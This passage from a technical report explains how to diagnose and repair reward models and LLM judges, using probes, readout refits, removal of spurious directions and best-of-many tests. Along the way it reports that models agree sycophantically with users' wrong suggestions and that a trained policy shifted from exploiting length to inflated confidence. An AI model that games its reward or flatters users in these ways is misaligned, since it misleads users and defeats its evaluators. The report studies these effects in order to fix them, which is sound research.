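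The proof covers the worst case, and trained judges aren't arbitrary functions. But in experiments with small neural networks on eight datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that both methods performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, so attributions to the coordinates of h are reliable in a reward model with a linear readout. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional Shapley values to future work.

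One proposed alternative is to change the input many times and record the output. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This guarantee assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a judge, editing one feature at a time takes much less computation.

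### Raters who want opposite things

A weight near zero can be the best fit to the labels. Suppose half of the raters like answers that end with a follow-up question and choose them 88% of the time, while the other half dislike them and choose them 12% of the time. Overall, these answers win half of their comparisons, so Bradley-Terry training gives the follow-up question a weight of zero, even though every rater cares about it.

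If the developer compares the judge with the average rater, the judge is right to give follow-up questions zero weight. But if the target is a user who likes follow-up questions, an answer with one should score 2 points higher, and the judge appears to ignore the feature. Refitting the readout on the same labels wouldn't help, because the best weight would still be zero.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the cause hidden context, meaning information that affects the ratings but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In the example, the judge is missing information about the rater rather than the answer, since adding the rater's group to its input would lower the best possible log loss from 0.693 to 0.365.

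Raters who don't care about follow-up questions would also choose these answers half the time. A second rater for each pair wouldn't show whether raters are split or indifferent, because two randomly chosen raters would agree half the time in either case. The developer needs the same rater to judge several such pairs. If raters are split, one rater's choices on two pairs will match about 79% of the time, compared with 50% if raters don't care.

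When groups of users differ in size and in how strongly they care, a reward model can learn to penalise content that benefits users on average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. They slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the few who qualify need the information badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 10. The average effect is +1.2, but 80% of comparisons favour the response that omits the grant, so the reward model learns to penalise mentioning it.

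Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fully fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by how often they would beat a randomly chosen alternative, a voting rule known as the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Whether the penalty on the grant is an error therefore depends on whether the judge should follow the votes or the average benefit, which we can't determine from the comparisons.

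To detect hidden context, they train reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They then calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

A low r² means that much of the variation in scores comes from something outside the input. In HH-RLHF, raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With another version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A value of 0.53 can therefore come from one objective or from two, so values are only comparable within the same version. Inconsistent raters also lower r², so a low value doesn't show that groups of raters have opposite preferences.

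### Which layer and which answers

The diagnosis also depends on where the developer draws the line between the representation and the readout. A factual error might be decodable at layer 16 of a 32-layer judge but not at layer 32. The error is then missing from the representation at layer 32, but if layers 17 to 32 count as part of the readout, the judge represents the error and ignores it. The second description suggests an easier repair, because the developer could attach a new readout to layer 16.

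A linear probe can fail at the last layer even if the feature is still there, because later layers might encode it nonlinearly. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* tested for this in CLIP by replacing the linear probe at the last layer with a nonlinear one, which raised the measure of spatial information only from 0.066 to 0.086. Together with probes on other words in the caption, this suggests that the final token had lost the spatial relation.

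The layer where a probe works best may not be the layer that most affects the output. Lu and colleagues copied activations between items in four models. Copying had its largest effect within about two layers of the best probe in the two base models, but ten layers later in the two instruction-tuned models. They also added the probe's direction to the activations of the small instruction-tuned model, which corrected none of its wrong answers. A developer who had only tried adding the direction would have underestimated what the model could use.

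A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which answers it is tested on. The invented judge from the start of the report has a weight of 0.5 on length and −0.4 on factual errors, so it prefers the accurate answer unless the inaccurate one is more than 0.8 units longer. It is always right on pairs of equal length and always wrong on pairs where the inaccurate answer is one unit longer. Removing an error raises the score by 0.4 in both sets, so the effect of an edit describes this judge better than its accuracy does. Real judges can also do worse than chance when surface features mislead them, as the judges Mukherjee and Sitaram tested did on LLMBar.

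Probes can also fail on new kinds of answers. *Compressed Computation* describes Marks's argument about XOR directions. If a developer trains an error probe only on short answers, the directions for "error" and "error XOR long" fit the training data equally well, but they give opposite results on long answers. In the paper's toy network, the XOR direction needs weights whose sum of squares is nearly six times as high, so a penalty on large weights would favour the error direction. The developer should still test the probe on long answers. Shaik and colleagues, however, trained probes on JudgeBench to predict which verdicts a swap would change, and these also worked on MT-Bench without retraining.

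### How the tests change with the type of judge

| Judge | Representation | Readout | How to adapt the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-feature classifier | The list of feature values it receives | Usually one weight per feature | Check the list before anything else. Refitting works, and attributions are exact if the readout is linear. |
| Scalar reward model | Final-layer activations at the last token | One linear layer | Probes, refits and edits all apply. Measure score differences between answers to the same prompt. |
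| Multi-objective reward model | Usually the same activations | A linear layer for each objective, and weights that combine them | Test each objective's score separately from the combining weights. |
| LLM judge | Activations just before the verdict | The unembedding rows for the verdict words | Vary the wording and the order of the answers before probing. |
| Judge that reasons in text | Activations at each position, and the text written so far | All later computation, including the writing | Average edits over several runs. State the position of every probe. |

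A multi-objective reward model can ignore a feature in two places: the objective that should measure it, or the weight that combines that objective with the others. If the accuracy objective lowers the score of an inaccurate answer by 2 points but has a combining weight of 0.05, the final score falls by only 0.1, and refitting the accuracy objective would be the wrong fix. When the combining weights depend on the prompt, as ArmoRM's do, the prompt can determine whether refusing raises or lowers the score. The readout can then handle the example of harmful and harmless requests even if h encodes a and b separately.

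A judge that reasons in text may work out a feature while it writes, so a probe at the end of the prompt could miss an arithmetic error that the judge identifies three sentences later. A probe just before the verdict could detect the error only because the judge has already written that the answer is wrong. To test whether the verdict depends on that statement, the developer can edit it to say the opposite and let the judge continue from there. If the verdict rarely changes over many runs, the judge is probably ignoring what it wrote, though it may instead be relying on the same evidence elsewhere in the text.

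## Repairing the judge and checking the diagnosis

Each diagnosis implies which repairs will work, so a developer can test it by repairing the judge. The test is informative only if the developer writes down beforehand which errors should disappear. A stronger base model, for example, will probably reduce errors of every kind, so an overall gain in accuracy is little evidence that the old model lacked a particular feature.

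### What each diagnosis predicts

| Diagnosis | Repair | Predicted result | Result that counts against the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input lacks the feature | Supply the source document, tool log or other material | Errors that depend on the material fall | An irrelevant text of the same length helps as much |
| The representation lacks it | Train the backbone on pairs that differ in the feature, use a stronger base model, or add the feature from a tool | Accuracy rises on pairs where the feature differs | A new readout on the old backbone does as well with the same labels |
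| The judge ignores it | Reweight or refit the readout, or remove a spurious direction | Accuracy rises on new pairs with the backbone frozen | Refitting gains nothing, but training every layer on the same labels does |
| Raters disagree about it | Relabel the pairs, or tell the judge whose preference to predict | Predictions of each rater's choices improve | Shuffling the raters' identities gives the same gain |

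A developer who suspects that a feature is missing can check before replacing the backbone. Let f be the feature's value from an outside source, such as a fact-checking tool's count of false claims. The developer fits one readout on h alone and another on h and f together, using the same labels. If their accuracies on new pairs are 82% and 88%, f adds 6 points that the readout couldn't get from h. If both reach 88%, h already contained what f adds, and the developer only needs to refit the judge's readout. A small training set can exaggerate the gap, because the second readout is given f directly, while the first has to learn to extract the same information from thousands of coordinates of h.

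How to repair contested labels depends on whether each rater is consistent. If raters often reverse their verdicts when they see a pair again, clearer instructions or more votes per pair may help. If raters are each consistent but disagree with one another, extra votes only give a better estimate of an average verdict that many of them disagree with.

### Removing a spurious direction

Deep Feature Reweighting refits the whole readout, but it takes less work to remove a single direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this on five open reward models: three from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

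To find a direction for length, they took correct answers to school mathematics problems and had a language model write a longer version of each. The direction p is the average difference between the two versions' final-layer activations, scaled to length 1 as in steering. The repair replaces h with

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

where α = 1 removes the direction completely. With a linear readout, the new score is

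w·h′ + b = (w − α(w·p)p)·h + b

The repair is therefore a restricted refit of the readout.

The test measured whether each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct answers 171 and the wordy correct answers 477.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before → after | Wordy correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
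| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The four newer models penalised length, so they rejected some correct answers for being wordy. In three of them, removing the direction raised accuracy on wordy answers by 8 to 19 points and hardly changed it on concise ones. These three models already encoded something that separates right answers from wrong ones, but the length penalty was overriding it.

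DeBERTa needs a different diagnosis. It did well on wordy answers only because it scored long ones higher. Without the length direction, it did slightly worse than guessing on both kinds, so the rest of its readout was no use for judging correctness on these pairs. Only a full refit could show whether its representation contains more information about correctness.

The models also penalised hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After Fein and colleagues removed a direction for hedging, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The penalty had also hidden a difference between questions a model got right and those it got wrong. Before the repair, Skywork's Llama model preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged version almost every time, whether it got the underlying MMLU question right (99.7%) or wrong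 (98.6%). Afterwards, it preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time on questions it got right and 33.7% on those it got wrong.

Position bias fell less evenly across models. On one set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions dropped from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but for Skywork's Llama model it stayed at about 7.6.

### What resisted, and what the repair cost

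Removing a direction for agreement didn't fix sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an answer the user suggests. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could judge correctly without the suggestion, the five models agreed with it 24–63% of the time. Removing the direction from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model cut this from 36.5% to 16.0% on one benchmark. But among questions the model got wrong without a suggestion, the share it got right when the user suggested the correct answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

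A linear classifier was often poor at separating helpful from harmful agreement in the models' activations, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.77, so removing one direction suppresses both. A repair would need to combine agreement with correctness, much as a judge of refusals has to combine the answer with the request.

Fein and colleagues also class a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models as resistant. The correlation between reward and how typical an answer was of a given model averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, with a maximum of 0.37. The evidence for resistance is weaker here, because removing one direction lowered a classifier's AUROC for style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, about as low as it fell for length.

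The successful repairs reduced accuracy only slightly. The average on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed length or position, and didn't change when they removed hedging. But their test for harm allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. Ai2's model lost 1.9 points when length was removed.

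Complete removal can also discard useful information. In a test with statements of low, medium or high confidence, complete removal raised the correlation between the confidence a model preferred and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's larger Qwen model. In Skywork's Llama model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it at 0.35. A developer should choose the removal strength α separately for each judge, using data that isn't in the final test.

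### Updating the top of a reward model during training

A repair to a reward model can become less effective over time because the reward model learns from the outputs of earlier language models, then scores a model that changes as it trains. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, treat this shift as a separate source of error in their theory of RLHF.

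Retraining the whole reward model at every step would take a lot of compute. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead freeze the reward model's own language model and update only the parts on top. Their method, R2M, trains the scoring head together with an attention module that takes as input the hidden states of the language model being trained. They compare it with updating the head alone. The table gives win rates under one reinforcement learning algorithm, and the dialogue figures are adjusted for length.

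| Reward model during training | Dialogue (Llama 3 8B) | Summarisation (Pythia 2.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Head updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating only the head helped slightly on dialogue and hurt performance on summarisation. Neither result is much evidence about ignored features, because the labels came from the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, the method labels the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If the head ignores factual errors, those errors won't affect the labels either. To repair an ignored feature by updating the head, a developer needs new labels from people or a verifier.

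R2M's larger gains suggest that the added hidden states carry information that the reward model's final vector lacks. When Huang and colleagues replaced these states with random noise, the dialogue win rate fell to 25.4%. But the attention module reads a state for every token, while an ordinary head reads only the last, so some of the gain may come from details at earlier tokens that the reward model's own activations might also hold. Running the module on the reward model's activations would test this.

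### Features whose importance depends on context

No fixed weight can repair a judge if the right weight changes with the situation. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, study this in robots. A robot's distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and not when it is cold, although the person's preference for safety is the same. For each feature φ, they learn a calibrated version

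φ′ = g(φ, s)

where s is the full situation, including the stove's temperature. When the stove is off, g should give every distance the same value. The reward is a weighted sum of these calibrated features.

To train g, they show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, or whether the two are equal. In simulations, the method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. That count leaves out the 100 to 300 questions each method needed beforehand to train its representation. The method also had trouble learning features that become flat when context makes them irrelevant, for example when the stove is off.

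A developer could ask raters similar questions about a language model's answers, such as which of two answers is accurate enough for its prompt. If the judge errs because the right weight on accuracy depends on context, a calibrated accuracy feature should improve its verdicts on both mathematics and poetry. A single new weight would improve its verdicts on one and worsen them on the other.

The same approach can model contested labels. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had 12 people teach a robot how far from a person to hold a utensil, depending on its sharpness. Six shared a general preference, and the other six described five variations of it. Each participant trained their own calibrated features, so nobody had to decide whose labels were right.

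### Why a better score on preference pairs isn't enough

Developers usually test a repaired judge on a fixed set of answer pairs, which can hide an error that matters once a system selects answers by their scores. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers have a serious flaw, and the judge always scores those answers highest. About 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the error lowers accuracy on the pairs by at most 2 points. But a system that picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers will pick a flawed one 47% of the time.

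Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a more general limit. Even if we know the true quality of every answer in a fixed test set, its scores can't always show whether a repair will improve the trained model, shift the bias to another feature or make the model worse. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best model under a reward r then gives answer y a probability proportional to

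π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The result depends on the answers that the starting model tends to give, which may differ from those in the test set.

A simplified case shows how a bias can move from one feature to another. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, with covariance c, and the reward gives length a weight of g. If a repair removes that weight, the formula implies that the trained model's average confidence changes by −cg/β. For the same judge, repair and test set, with g = 0.5 and β = 1, average confidence stays the same if c = 0 but rises by 0.3 if c = −0.6.

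Lamparth and colleagues also found a side effect in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a Skywork reward model's scores, with and without a penalty on length. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens and didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. They conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence. Shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy by leaving the model less room to work out the facts. They surveyed 30 published works on similar repairs, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such side effects.

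A useful repair can also lower a benchmark score. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) first trained linear heads on frozen models that process images and text, teaching them to score a real caption above a copy with an altered detail. They then sampled 16 answers per prompt from the language model they wanted to improve, labelled the answers with automatic verifiers, and trained a new head on 3,462 pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

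Captions chosen by the new head had a hallucination rate 5.1 points lower than the model's default captions. Because the backbone stayed frozen, the new head seems to have repaired an ignored feature. But it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the earlier heads. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to the training pairs, 70% of which were about whether answers to questions were correct.

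The caption result has a weakness, because the same measure supplied the training labels and the final score. The measure counts mentions of objects that aren't in the image, so a head could score well by choosing captions that name fewer objects. Human ratings of the chosen captions would show whether they are better overall.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

A developer can test a repaired judge on the kind of choice it will actually make:

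1. Have the language model write 16 to 64 answers to each of several hundred new prompts.
2. Have the old judge and the repaired judge each choose their highest-scoring answer.
3. Have people, or a verifier that played no part in the repair, score the winners without knowing which judge chose them.
4. Compare the winners' length, stated confidence and sycophancy, along with any other feature that the repair might have affected.

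The scores mean more next to those of a random answer and of the best answer in each pool. The share of the possible gain that a judge achieves is

(chosen − random) / (best − random)

In Li and colleagues' test on generated images, random choice passed the verifier 76.5% of the time, and the best possible choice passed 95.6% of the time. Their retrained head beat random choice by 5.4 points (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3), about 28% of the possible gain. A head trained only on captions did 6.5 points worse than random choice.

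The comparison should also include alternatives that need no reward training. On questions where the most common answer was often wrong, one of the paper's trained heads beat a majority vote by 10.8 points, while scoring answers by their likelihood under a language model beat it by 9.2.

On this check, the length repair in *One Bias After Another* made little difference to four of the five reward models. When the models chose among 64 answers to school mathematics problems, removing a length direction raised their average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa accounted for the whole gain, rising from 32.8% to 36.4%, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. Ai2's model had gained 19 points on the deliberately wordy answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with length among ordinary answers to the same question, so there was little length bias to remove.

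Developers should measure such correlations separately for each prompt, since the judge will choose among answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues pooled answers to many prompts, they found that an earlier calibration method lowered the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

A judge that chooses well may still add little when its choices are used as training data. Li and colleagues trained a captioning model on pairs of its own outputs. Pairs picked by the verified head reduced the model's hallucination rate from 44.6% to 41.4%, and random pairs reduced it to 41.2%. Anyone who plans to train on a judge's scores should therefore also test them in a short training run. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a repair with at least two different starting models.

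### A checklist for diagnosis and repair

| Step | Data needed | Stopping rule | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the labels | Three or more votes per pair on a few hundred pairs | Stop the diagnosis if the judge is already close to the label ceiling | Counting disagreement between raters as the judge's error |
| 2. Check the input | The same items with and without the material, and with an irrelevant text | Stop when the true material clearly helps and the irrelevant text doesn't, or when neither the full material nor a short extract helps | Taking no gain as proof that the judge already had the information |
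| 3. Probe for the feature | Answers labelled for the feature, including good and bad answers to the same prompts | Stop when the probe beats its controls, or when it fails and a dedicated model succeeds on the full text | Assuming that the score uses whatever a probe can decode |
| 4. Refit the readout | New labelled pairs, balanced for the suspected spurious feature | Stop when more training pairs no longer raise accuracy on held-out pairs | Taking a poorly fitted readout as proof of a missing feature |
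| 5. Edit the feature | Matched versions of answers, with raters' choices between them | Stop when the interval around the effect is narrow enough to compare with the raters' preference | Crediting the feature with the effect of another change in the rewrite |
| 6. Search for unlisted features | Relabelled errors, and a second set of prompts for confirmation | Stop when no new candidate predicts errors on the second set | Trusting a feature's name without testing it |
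| 7. Make the repair | New pairs, and a written prediction of which errors will fall | Keep the diagnosis if those errors fall and a rival repair does worse. Otherwise return to step 2. | Treating any gain in accuracy as confirmation |
| 8. Choose the best of many | 16 to 64 answers per prompt, with independent scores for the winners | Accept the repair if the winners improve and no harmful feature becomes more common | Treating a higher benchmark score as proof of a better judge |
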